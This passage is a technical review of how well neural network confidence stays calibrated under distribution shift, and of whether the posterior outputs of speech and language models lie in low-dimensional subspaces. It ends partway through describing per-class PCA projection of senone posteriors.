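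When the calibration and test data come from the same distribution, rescaling all the logits by a single number is often enough. In this setting, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. Multiplying the logits by a full matrix, which has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, overfitted the 5,000 calibration images and raised the ECE to 0.255. When they gave each class its own factor, the fitted factors were nearly equal, which suggests that the logits were mostly wrong by a common scale.

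### The same temperature on shifted inputs

Suppose a two-class network produces a logit gap of 4 on familiar photographs and is right about 88% of the time. The fitted temperature is 2, because a gap of 4/2 gives a confidence of 0.88. On blurred photographs, the gap is still 4 but only 60% of the network's predictions are right. The correct temperature would now be about 10, but the fitted temperature still gives a confidence of 0.88. If the blur had instead halved the gap to 2, the confidence would have fallen to 0.73, which would be right if accuracy had also fallen to 73%. A fixed temperature therefore stays accurate under shift only if the logits shrink by an amount that matches the drop in accuracy.

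In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this, fitting temperatures on clean data and then measuring calibration on shifted data. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, in 16 ways at five strengths each. For a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values. Each cell in the table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of a dataset, then the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

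| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted images, but much less as the distortion grew. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse. This could happen if the temperature fitted on the clean data was below 1, which would sharpen probabilities that the shift had already made too sharp.

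The last two methods average several predictions. Dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their posterior vectors. Training pushes the networks to agree near the training data, but not elsewhere. For example, three networks might each give probability 0.9 to the class of a familiar image, for an average of 0.9, but if two give a class 0.9 on an unfamiliar image and the third gives it 0.05, the average is 0.62. An ensemble can lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs this way without any examples of them, but averaging doesn't lower the confidence when all the networks make the same confident mistake.

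Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembling five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift, so the ensemble's advantage was not simply due to its size. On the advertising data, the ensemble's ECE was slightly worse than the uncalibrated network's, but its median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385).

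A fixed temperature also has limits outside image classification. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested the language model Mistral-7B on shifted data and found that a fitted temperature removed only part of its overconfidence. Some calibrators for networks that classify the nodes of a graph learn a separate temperature for every node. According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), these fail in the same way, because they too learn their temperatures from unshifted data, which contain no information about the shift.

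### Reweighting the calibration set

Importance weighting fits the temperature as if the calibration examples had come from the new conditions. Each labelled source example gets a weight equal to the density ratio, $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which is large for inputs that are more common in the target data. The new temperature minimises the weighted log loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\bigl[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)\bigr]$$

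This works because $p_s(x)\,w(x) = p_t(x)$. If the relation between inputs and classes is unchanged, the weighted loss on the source data equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the target data. The method needs target inputs to estimate the weights, but no target labels.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, states two conditions for this to work. The relation $p(y \mid x)$ must be the same in both settings, and every kind of input in the target data must also occur in the source data. The study also warns that the failure of one weighting procedure does not show that $p(y \mid x)$ has changed, because the estimated weights may be inaccurate.

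Suppose 10% of 1,000 calibration images are blurred, but half of the images in deployment are. Each blurred image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each sharp one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. A common formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives 360, so the weighted set is about as informative as 360 unweighted examples. If only 1% of the calibration images are blurred, each blurred image gets a weight of 50, the effective sample size falls to about 40, and the fitted temperature depends heavily on the ten blurred images.

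One way to limit the weights is the relative density ratio, which *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses because ordinary ratios become unstable where training data are sparse:

$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{\alpha\, p_t(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_s(x)}$$

The adjusted weight can never exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a weight of 50 becomes 8.5. Another option is to raise the weights to a power between 0, which ignores the shift, and 1, which corrects for it fully. Both methods make the estimate more stable but leave the correction incomplete. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on things the user doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated ratios are.

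Importance weighting would be hard to apply to a speech recogniser that moves from headsets to distant microphones. Headset recordings contain hardly any frames with heavy room echo, so a few frames would carry nearly all the weight. Echo also changes the relation between sounds and senones, which importance weighting assumes stays the same.

### A temperature for each input

Even with perfect weights, importance weighting produces one temperature for the whole target dataset. Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusts the temperature for each input. It compares the input's features at several layers of the network with those of the nearest training examples. In the blurred-photograph example, a photograph with familiar features would keep a temperature of about 2. One with features far from any training example might get a temperature of 10, which would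 lower its confidence from 0.88 to 0.60.

This method needs no target data for fitting, but it needs access to the network's internal layers and to stored training features. It assumes that accuracy falls as the distance from the training data grows. That is plausible, but a change of background could move the features far from the training data without making the object harder to recognise. When Roschewitz and colleagues added density-aware calibration to several other calibrators, it helped substantially on mammograms from a different scanner, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on chest X-rays and two collections of ordinary photographs.

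Another approach sets the temperature for a prediction according to how its confidence ranks among other predictions. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that ranks are more stable than raw confidences, because a shift that scales all the logits leaves the ranks roughly unchanged. The method relies on the order staying roughly the same, and it would not correct a shift that makes predictions less accurate without changing their confidence.

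### Matching expected accuracy at each confidence level

Importance weighting tries to make the source inputs resemble the target inputs as a whole. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, show that calibration requires less than this. Let $S$ be the posterior vector that the network outputs. If $p(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, the class frequencies among inputs with posterior vector $S$ are the same in both settings exactly when

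$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_s(x \mid S)}\bigl[p(y = k \mid x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t(x \mid S)}\bigl[p(y = k \mid x)\bigr] \quad \text{for every } k$$

This is because the frequency of a class among inputs with the same output is the average of that class's true probability over those inputs. Suppose a network assigns 0.8 confidence to two kinds of image, and its prediction is right with probability 0.9 for the easy kind and 0.7 for the hard kind. If the source data contain equal numbers of each, 80% of these predictions are right. If three quarters of the target images are hard, only 75% are right. If the target images are entirely different but still half easy and half hard, calibration doesn't change.

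Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training penalty. During training, the network processes labelled source data and unlabelled target data. An extra output layer, trained on source labels, estimates $p(y \mid x)$ for every input. The method then groups inputs with similar posterior vectors, averages the estimates separately for source and target inputs in each group, and penalises the difference. The total penalty is

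$$L = \sum_{j} w_j\,\bigl\lVert \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{s,j} - \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{t,j} \bigr\rVert$$

where $w_j$ is the share of target inputs in group $j$. Training minimises this together with the usual log loss. The weak point is the extra output layer. It learns only from source labels but has to estimate probabilities for target inputs, so it can go wrong there for the same reasons as the original classifier.

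To evaluate the method, Dong and colleagues trained networks on some image collections and tested them on others. The table gives the ECE on the target data. TransCal is the importance-weighting method, and PseudoCal creates artificial target data by blending images. The last column comes from a network whose calibration training used target labels, which are normally unavailable.

| Target data and network | No calibration | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | With target labels |
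|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, LeNet-5 | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| SVHN house numbers, LeNet-5 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| Sketches in seven classes, DenseNet-121 | 0.236 | 0.229 | 0.091 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Sketches in 1,000 classes, ResNet-152 | 0.643 | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.173 | 0.146 | 0.015 |

Temperature scaling hardly changed the ECE on any of these targets. Importance weighting more than halved it on the seven-class sketches, lowered it slightly on the MNIST digits and the 1,000-class sketches, and raised it slightly on the house numbers. Among the methods that use no target labels, expectation consistency loss did best in all four rows, though PseudoCal came close in two. The comparison with temperature scaling is uneven because temperature scaling uses no target data, whereas expectation consistency loss requires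 retraining the network for each target. The last column shows how much target labels would help. On the house numbers, they would have removed nearly all of the remaining error.

Predictions can become better calibrated and still be too inaccurate to be useful. DenseNet-40, another network in the same test, had an ECE of 0.808 on the house numbers before calibration. An overconfident network with that ECE can be right at most 19% of the time, while guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time. Expectation consistency loss lowered the ECE to 0.384, but accuracy fell by about a percentage point.

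### Estimating the new class frequencies

The correction for label shift needs the new class frequencies. Two established methods estimate them from unlabelled target data.

The older method uses the classifier's known error rates. Suppose that, on labelled source data, a test flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. At a new hospital it flags 41% of patients. If a share $\pi$ of all patients there is sick, then $0.9\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.41$, so $\pi = 0.3$. With more classes, the same calculation inverts the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for members of each true class.

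The other method, expectation maximisation, is the repeated correcting and averaging described earlier. Suppose the same test was developed on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. The correct probability of illness is then 0.82 for a flagged patient and 0.11 for an unflagged one. At the new hospital, these probabilities average $0.41 \times 0.82 + 0.59 \times 0.11 = 0.40$. Correcting each probability for a prevalence of 0.40 instead of 0.50 and averaging again gives 0.35. Repeating the process gives 0.33, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.30, the same answer as before.

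Zhang and colleagues say that expectation maximisation has worked better than inverting the confusion matrix in earlier comparisons, provided that the classifier is well calibrated first. Their own method, which starts from the most confident predictions, doesn't need full calibration. It mainly needs the correct class to have the highest probability after each update. The share of target predictions it trusts at the start equals the classifier's lowest recall for any class on validation data, where recall is the share of a class's examples identified correctly. If the lowest recall is 80%, the method starts with the most confident 80% of target predictions.

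All three methods fail if the appearance of the classes changes too. If a new scanner at the second hospital causes the test to flag 70% of sick patients instead of 90%, the test flags 35% of all patients instead of 41%. The confusion-matrix method then estimates the prevalence as 0.21, although it is still 0.30. The user gets no warning, because a lower prevalence could produce the same share of flagged patients.

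### Realistic shifts in eight image tasks

Artificial blur and noise may not represent the shifts that occur in use. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore compared calibration methods on eight tasks with more realistic changes, such as wildlife cameras in new places, mammograms from other scanners, eye photographs from other hospitals and drawings in place of photographs. They trained 420 models, starting some from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad image collections.

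The study compared ordinary log loss with several losses that discourage high confidence. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the other classes in the training labels. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the correct class gets 0.955 and each of the others gets 0.005. Entropy regularisation directly rewards outputs that spread probability across classes. Before any post-training calibration, models trained from scratch with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, their ECE was half that of models trained with log loss. After post-training calibration, no loss was consistently better than log loss.

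For single models, the most effective addition was a set of texture pictures unrelated to the task, which Roschewitz and colleagues mixed into the calibration set in a quantity equal to about a tenth of its original size. Temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well under shift as a method designed for shift. The pictures helped even with medical scans, which look nothing like them. But they often made calibration worse on familiar data, which suggests that part of the gain came from lowering confidence everywhere. Lower confidence improves calibration when the target data are harder than the source data, but worsens it otherwise.

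Starting from a foundation model improved calibration under shift regardless of the calibration method. A further test indicated that the gain came from pretraining rather than model size. Ensembles of three models also improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging worked better under shift, while fitting one after averaging worked better on in-distribution data. Using the texture pictures often worsened the ensembles' calibration, possibly because averaging had already lowered their confidence.

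Papers on newer training methods also report better calibration under shift. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on one set of questions and tested it on three others. Its method reduced a variant of the ECE by an average of 31% relative to the second-best method on each test set.

### Satellite images under cloud

Temperature scaling works less well under stronger shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, 15 of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial images. An encoder turns an image into a list of features, and in this study a linear layer turned those features into class probabilities. They kept the encoders fixed and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images.

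On clean images, the encoders averaged 84% accuracy, and their ECE was typically below 0.04. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and temperature scaling did not reduce the ECE. With scaling, the ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs.

It is odd that the specialised encoders did worse, since the two groups were almost equally accurate and well calibrated on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues found that the specialised encoders' features changed less when clouds appeared, even though they lost just as much information about the classes. If the features barely change, the linear layer's confidence will barely fall. This would also be a problem for density-aware calibration, which needs unfamiliar inputs to have unfamiliar features. The evidence is only correlational,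 though, and the two groups differed in architecture and size. The specialised encoders' worse results also don't contradict the benefit of foundation models in the eight-task study, which compared them with networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned the whole network.

Ensembles helped somewhat at the third level of cloud, but not reliably. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Each ensemble consisted of five linear layers on the same fixed encoder. Their predictions could differ less than those of independently trained networks, so the result is only weak evidence against ensembles in general.

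A Gaussian-process output layer did better under heavy cloud. It uses a probability distribution over many functions consistent with the training data, rather than one fitted function, and its predictions account for how much those functions differ. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved the signed ECE (average confidence minus accuracy, so positive values mean overconfidence). But on clean images it tripled the ordinary ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108. It is therefore a good choice only for users who expect heavy cloud most of the time.

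Confidence also became less useful for finding errors. On heavily clouded images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions barely improved accuracy, because many of the mistakes were among the confident ones. At the fifth level, clouds covered the whole image and accuracy fell to 15%. Where a cloud hides the ground completely, adjusting the probabilities cannot recover the information needed to recognise the class. Clean data did not help with choosing an encoder either, because the ranking of the encoders by ECE on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under heavy cloud.

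### When annotators disagree about the label

All these measurements count a prediction as right if it matches a single label, but people often disagree about what the label should be. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used two datasets with many people's answers for each example. One has about 51 answers for each CIFAR-10 test image, and the other has 100 judgments for each ambiguous sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full distribution of answers, then compared the probabilities from each with people's answers on held-out examples.

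The temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score than the one fitted to people's answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gap was only 0.002 to 0.003 for the images, but 0.045 to 0.134 for the sentences. The temperature fitted to people's answers was always higher, at 1.26 to 3.48 times the other. Isotonic regression, a more flexible calibration method, showed the same pattern. The largest gaps are hard to interpret because those models were right only about half the time on a task with three classes. The sentence gaps may also partly reflect a shift in the examples, because Dogah fitted the temperature for people's answers to the same ambiguous collection that supplied the test examples, which gave it an advantage.

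Dogah attributes the problem to an assumption that every input has one certain label. The log loss doesn't require this assumption. The bias comes from labelling by majority vote, which hides disagreement. If 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog, a majority vote labels every such image "cat", and the fitted probability of "cat" moves towards 1. Labelling each image with one randomly chosen person's answer would move it towards 0.6.

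Forced alignment raises a similar question for speech, because it gives every frame a single senone, even on the border between two sounds. If the aligner places borders too early about as often as too late, its labels are much like randomly chosen answers. If it consistently places them too early, a network can be well calibrated against the labels and still be wrong about the sounds.

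## Why correct outputs might lie in low-dimensional subspaces

Unlike a temperature, projection can move probability from an irrelevant senone to a related one. Whether this brings the output closer to the truth depends on three assumptions:

- The correct posterior vectors of one class vary in only a few directions.
- Errors are spread over many other directions.
- The subspaces of different classes barely overlap.

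Each of these conditions can fail separately. Projection removes information if correct outputs vary in many directions, and it keeps errors that follow the same few directions as correct outputs. If two classes share a subspace, a method that must infer the class from the output may pick the wrong class and move the output towards it.

The third assumption comes from a theorem about disjoint subspaces, which meet only at the origin. The theorem applies to methods that rebuild a vector from a dictionary containing examples of every class while keeping the sum of the absolute weights small. Under certain conditions, it guarantees that only examples from the vector's own class get any weight. Dighe, Luyet and colleagues (2016) argue in *Exploiting Low-Dimensional Structures to Enhance DNN Based Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that senone subspaces are probably disjoint because each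 training label names a single senone, but they don't prove it. Disjointness is also a weak property by itself, because two lines through the origin one degree apart are disjoint, yet a small error can move a point from one to the other.

### Why senones share probability

If every frame contained one sound that resembled no other, the ideal output would be 1 for one senone and 0 for the rest. The outputs of each class would then have rank 1. Dighe gives two reasons to expect the rank to be higher than 1 but still low.

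One possible reason is the length of the input. The network receives nine frames at a time, covering about 105 milliseconds of sound. A senone is usually shorter than this, so a window labelled with one senone often contains parts of its neighbours. Only some sounds commonly follow one another, so the same combinations recur.

The other reason is the decision tree that defines the senones. For example, all variants of the middle of one vowel start from the same root and differ only in their neighbouring sounds. They sound alike, so the network tends to divide probability among them in a similar way each time.

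Both reasons are plausible, but they weaken the claim that subspaces barely overlap. Suppose frames near the border between senones A and B get probabilities of about 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B when the label is A, and the reverse when it is B. Both sets of outputs lie in the same plane. The more probability a senone's correct outputs give to related senones, the more its subspace overlaps with theirs.

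Dighe and colleagues checked the overlap on Numbers'95. They rebuilt test outputs from a dictionary with about 100 atoms per senone, then summed the weights on each senone's atoms. For frames of a given senone, these sums had an average effective rank of 1. They took this as confirmation that the method selects the right subspace. But the rank would also be 1 if 60% of the weight for those frames always went to the right senone and 40% to a related one, so the check shows that the mixture is stable but doesn't show that it contains only one class.

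A test on whole words has a similar weakness. Dighe took four training recordings of each of 75 words and made 15 templates per word by averaging every combination of one to four recordings. For 85% of 464 test recordings, the closest template was an average of two or three recordings. A single recording was closest for 5%, and the average of all four for 10%. Dighe concludes that combinations of a few examples describe speech best. But each word had ten templates made from two or three recordings and only one made from all four. Per template, the shares were about 1% for single recordings, 6% for pairs, 12% for triples and 10% for all four. The test is good evidence that averaging helps, but only weakly supports using a subspace rather than a single overall average.

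### Measuring the effective rank

Dighe and colleagues measured how many directions the outputs of one class use. They grouped posterior vectors by their senone in the forced alignment and separated correct vectors, whose largest entry belonged to the aligned senone, from incorrect ones. For each senone they built matrices of 1,000 vectors, took logarithms and computed the effective rank at 95% of the variability. Dighe later applied the same method to AMI. The table gives averages over all senones.

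| Posterior vectors | Number of classes | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers'95, network output | 557 | 36.6 | 45.5 |
| Numbers'95, after dictionary projection | 557 | 11.9 | 21.7 |
| Numbers'95, after robust PCA | 557 | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| AMI, network output | 4,007 | 36.9 | 48.9 |

Robust PCA splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a part with few nonzero entries, and the table gives the rank of the low-rank part. Dighe and colleagues call 7.6 the true dimension of the senone subspaces. But robust PCA looks for a low-rank matrix, and dictionary projection rebuilds each vector from a few atoms, so both methods would tend to lower the rank even if they discarded useful information. The network's own outputs are therefore better evidence.

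Taking logarithms also affects what the rank measures. A fall from 0.000001 to 0.00000001 changes the logarithm by 4.6, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 changes it by only 2.2. With hundreds of classes, most probabilities are tiny, so the effective rank mainly describes how the small ones vary. That variation matters in speech recognition, but it has little to do with confidence in the top class.

Another problem is that most of the logarithms are large negative numbers, so the average vector can account for nearly all the measured variability unless someone subtracts it first. Suppose a 557-by-1,000 matrix contained independent random numbers with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The average would account for 94% of the variability, and the effective rank would be about 32. With a standard deviation of 2.6, the rank would be about 47. Subtracting the average first would raise the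 rank to over 400 in both cases. Dighe and colleagues do not specify whether they subtracted it for Numbers'95. If they didn't, their ranks of 36.6 and 45.5 would not rule out pure noise.

*Low-Rank and Sparse Soft Targets to Learn Better DNN Acoustic Models* (Dighe, Asaei and Bourlard, 2016) reports a more convincing measurement on AMI. It defines each senone's matrix as log posteriors with the class average subtracted. With 10,000 vectors per senone, correct and incorrect together, the average effective rank was 44. Random numbers would have needed hundreds of directions. The outputs of a senone on AMI therefore seem to vary in few directions, at least when the recordings resemble the training data.

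### Why mistakes have a higher rank

Dighe attributes the higher rank of incorrect outputs to high-dimensional noise. A simpler explanation is that incorrect outputs mix more predicted classes. If a network had no noise and output one fixed vector for each class it predicted, its outputs for the correctly classified frames of a senone would all be identical and have a rank of 1. If it mistook other frames of that senone for ten different senones, the incorrect outputs would contain ten different vectors and could have a rank of 10.

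This probably causes some of the measured difference, because "incorrect" covers every kind of mismatch with the aligned senone, including frames where the network was right and the alignment was slightly wrong. A fairer comparison would fix both the aligned and the predicted senone, then compare groups of equal size. Neither the thesis nor the 2016 papers report this comparison.

The difference is also modest. On AMI, the mistakes needed 12 more directions than the correct outputs, in a 4,007-dimensional space. Noise spread over most of that space would have raised the rank far more, unless it made up only a small part of the variability. The measurements fit errors that have their own structure at least as well as they fit unstructured noise.

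### The limit set by the last layer

Some low-dimensional structure is unavoidable, because the output layer usually has fewer inputs than classes. Let $h$ be the $d$ numbers that the last hidden layer passes on, where $d$ is its width. The output layer multiplies them by a matrix $W$, with one row per class, and adds biases $b$. The logits are $z = Wh + b$, and taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

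$$\log \mathbf{p} = b + Wh - c(h)\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad c(h) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The term $Wh$ is a combination of the $d$ columns of $W$, and the last term is a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$. Every log posterior vector therefore lies in an affine subspace, a flat sheet that need not pass through the origin, with at most $d+1$ dimensions. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, give a short proof of the equivalent limit for networks without biases.

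The derivation makes no assumption about the input. A clean headset recording, a distant one full of echo and random noise all produce log posteriors on the same sheet. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span its directions, then

$$b + QQ^{\top}(\log \mathbf{p} - b) = \log \mathbf{p}$$

for every output. Projection onto the whole sheet changes nothing and always leaves a residual of zero. A correction has to come from a smaller subspace, such as one for each class.

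The AMI speech network has 4,007 classes and a last hidden layer of width 1,200, so its log posteriors can vary in at most 1,201 dimensions. An effective rank of 37 should therefore be compared with 1,201 instead of 4,007, though 37 is still only 3% of the maximum. The Numbers'95 speech network has 557 classes and a last hidden layer of width 1,024, so its architecture doesn't limit the dimensions in this way. The two networks nevertheless had almost the same effective rank for correct outputs, which suggests that the limit doesn't explain the low ranks within classes.

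The limit applies only to logarithms. For example, with three classes and a single hidden unit $h$ with weights 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are proportional to $(1, t, t^2)$, where $t = e^h$. The log posteriors all lie in one plane, but the probabilities for $t = 1$, 2 and 3 are proportional to (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 9), which are linearly independent. The Idiap work uses logarithms for the projection onto principal components but probabilities for the dictionaries, so the last layer does not guarantee that a small dictionary can represent these probabilities.

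A narrow last layer also doesn't prevent correct or overconfident predictions. Godey and Artzi prove that, for any number of classes N, two hidden units are enough to give the most likely class any probability from 1/N up to almost 1. They place the class weights at different points on a circle. A feature vector that points towards a class's weights makes that class the most likely, and lengthening the vector raises its probability. A long vector that points towards the wrong class's weights therefore produces a confident mistake.

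Modern language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), have a tighter constraint. Most of them normalise the last hidden features to a fixed length before the output layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that this puts every output on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. In its comparison of several models, each model's outputs lay orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to the others'. The ellipse can identify which model produced an output, but it can't separate right predictions from wrong ones, since both lie on it.

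### Neural collapse

A stronger reason to expect few directions within a class comes from networks trained beyond the point where they classify every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three types of network on seven image datasets. As training continued, the last-layer features of each class shrank towards their average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, became equally long and moved as far apart as possible, so that with $C$ classes the cosine of the angle between any two approached $-1/(C-1)$. The output weights of each class lined up with its average, and the network in effect assigned each input to the class with the nearest average.

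Complete collapse would support the assumption that correct outputs lie along few directions, since every training example of a class would get the same posterior vector. But it would remove the patterns that projection is meant to use. The symmetry gives all the wrong classes the same probability, so a network trained on digits would give an image of a 4 the same probability of being a 9 as of being a 0. In speech, senones that share a root with the correct one would get no more probability than unrelated ones.

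The full symmetric arrangement is also impossible for the AMI network. Papyan and colleagues' definition requires at least as many feature dimensions as classes, and the AMI network has 1,200 feature dimensions for 4,007 classes. The Numbers'95 network is wide enough, but the measured ranks provide no evidence that its outputs had collapsed.

Collapse is often incomplete in image networks too. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variation in the 2020 measurements ranged from about 0.0001 on MNIST to more than 1 on ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the same kind of ratio on two image and two text datasets and found no strong evidence of collapse within a standard number of training steps.

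These measurements mostly describe training data, while projection has to work on new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that corrupting images, a form of distribution shift, generally changed the distribution of last-layer features more than that of middle-layer features.

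Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, studied how such a shift changes image features by adding noise or snow to ImageNet photographs. They compared the direction of each image's features with the output weights of its true class and its predicted class. The features of misclassified images were much closer to the weights of the predicted class than to those of the true class, and the gap widened as the corruption got stronger.

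Part of this result is true almost by definition, because if all classes have weights of equal length and no biases, the predicted class is the one whose weights are closest in direction to the features. The growing gap is more informative. It suggests that stronger corruption moves features decisively towards one wrong class instead of scattering them among many, which counts against the assumption that errors are spread over many other directions. However, the features of misclassified images were still farther, on average, from the predicted class's weights than the features of correctly classified images were, so some sign of the error remained.

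### Low-rank logits in language models

Language models can help test whether low rank is a property of the world or only of the network. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted which tokens followed about 84,000 strings in a large text collection, then searched for the logits of rank 2,560 that best reproduced these frequencies. This rank is the limit set by the width of a 2.8-billion-parameter model in the study. The fitted logits matched the frequencies much better than any of the trained models did, including one with 12 billion parameters.

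This suggests that the true probabilities can be close to low-rank too. The test was easier than training a model, though, because each string had its own freely chosen features and the fit didn't have to work on new strings. Strings that always have the same continuation are also easy to fit in few dimensions, as Godey and Artzi's circle shows. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for a much larger sample.

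Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low-rank structure beyond what a model's last layer imposes. They combined up to 10,000 text beginnings with as many continuations, and recorded the model's logits for 50 likely next tokens after each combination. In the resulting matrix, each row corresponds to a beginning and each column to a continuation and a token. The last layer limits the rank of the columns for any one continuation, but that limit doesn't apply to the whole matrix.

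The singular values of this matrix fell roughly as a power law, $\sigma_i \approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$. For most of the trained models, $\alpha$ was slightly above 0.5, and for OLMo-7b, a model with seven billion parameters, it was 0.536. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, then for any chosen accuracy, a fixed rank is enough to approximate the matrix however large it becomes, whereas below 0.5 the required rank grows with the matrix.

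An exponent of 0.536 is barely above the threshold, so the fixed rank may be very large. If 10,000 singular values followed that power law exactly, it would take about 5,000 of them to keep 95% of the variability. The real figure could be lower, since Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of the fit. "Low rank" here is therefore a much weaker claim than an effective rank of 37 for one senone. A more practical measure is the change in next-token probabilities when a low-rank matrix replaces the original. This error fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500.

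Training produced this structure. An untrained model had an exponent of 0.374, and the low-rank pattern appeared early in training. Comparing with an untrained model matters because some regularities appear without any learning. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) reports that a model's logits, sorted from largest to smallest, fell almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of their rank. The fit explained over 99% of the variation, but sorted random numbers from a bell curve fitted about equally well. Only the slope clearly reflected training. It was about 0.2 at the start of training and between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained models.

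Whether low-rank structure survives a shift depends partly on how we measure it. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) measures the average error over texts drawn from the model's own distribution. A low-rank approximation could fit unusual inputs badly without changing this average much.

Golowich and colleagues tested this more directly by shuffling all the tokens of the continuations into nonsense. The main relations between the beginnings stayed largely the same, so a combination of beginnings that predicted the logits for another before the shuffle usually still did afterwards. They then generated continuations of ordinary text by combining a model's logits for nonsense beginnings. The errors were generally larger than with ordinary beginnings, but smaller than those of the methods they compared it with, which included using an earlier version of the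 model.

So at least some low-rank structure survives a severe shift. However, this structure consists of relations between texts, while projection of posterior vectors relies on relations between classes. The experiment also compared outputs with the model's own predictions rather than with correct answers. The structure's survival could even hinder error correction, since projection would keep any errors that share it.

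## Projection onto the principal components of each class

If the correct outputs for a class vary along only a few directions, principal component analysis (PCA) can find those directions from examples. It works like singular value decomposition, but subtracts the average of the points first. In 2016, Dighe and colleagues applied PCA separately to each senone's log posterior vectors. They called the resulting directions eigenposteriors, after the eigenfaces used to describe photographs of faces with a few numbers.

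### The algorithm

For a network with $K$ classes, the procedure for class $k$ has six steps:

1. Collect $N$ posterior vectors from frames that the forced alignment assigns to class $k$. Dighe and colleagues used up to 10,000 per senone.
2. Take the logarithm of every entry and subtract the class average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ of these logarithms, which gives $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_t = \ln \mathbf{p}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k$.
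3. Put the centred vectors side by side in a matrix $M$, compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{N-1} M M^{\top}$, and find its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keep the first $l$, just enough to hold a chosen share $\sigma$ of the total variance. They form the columns of a matrix $D_k$.
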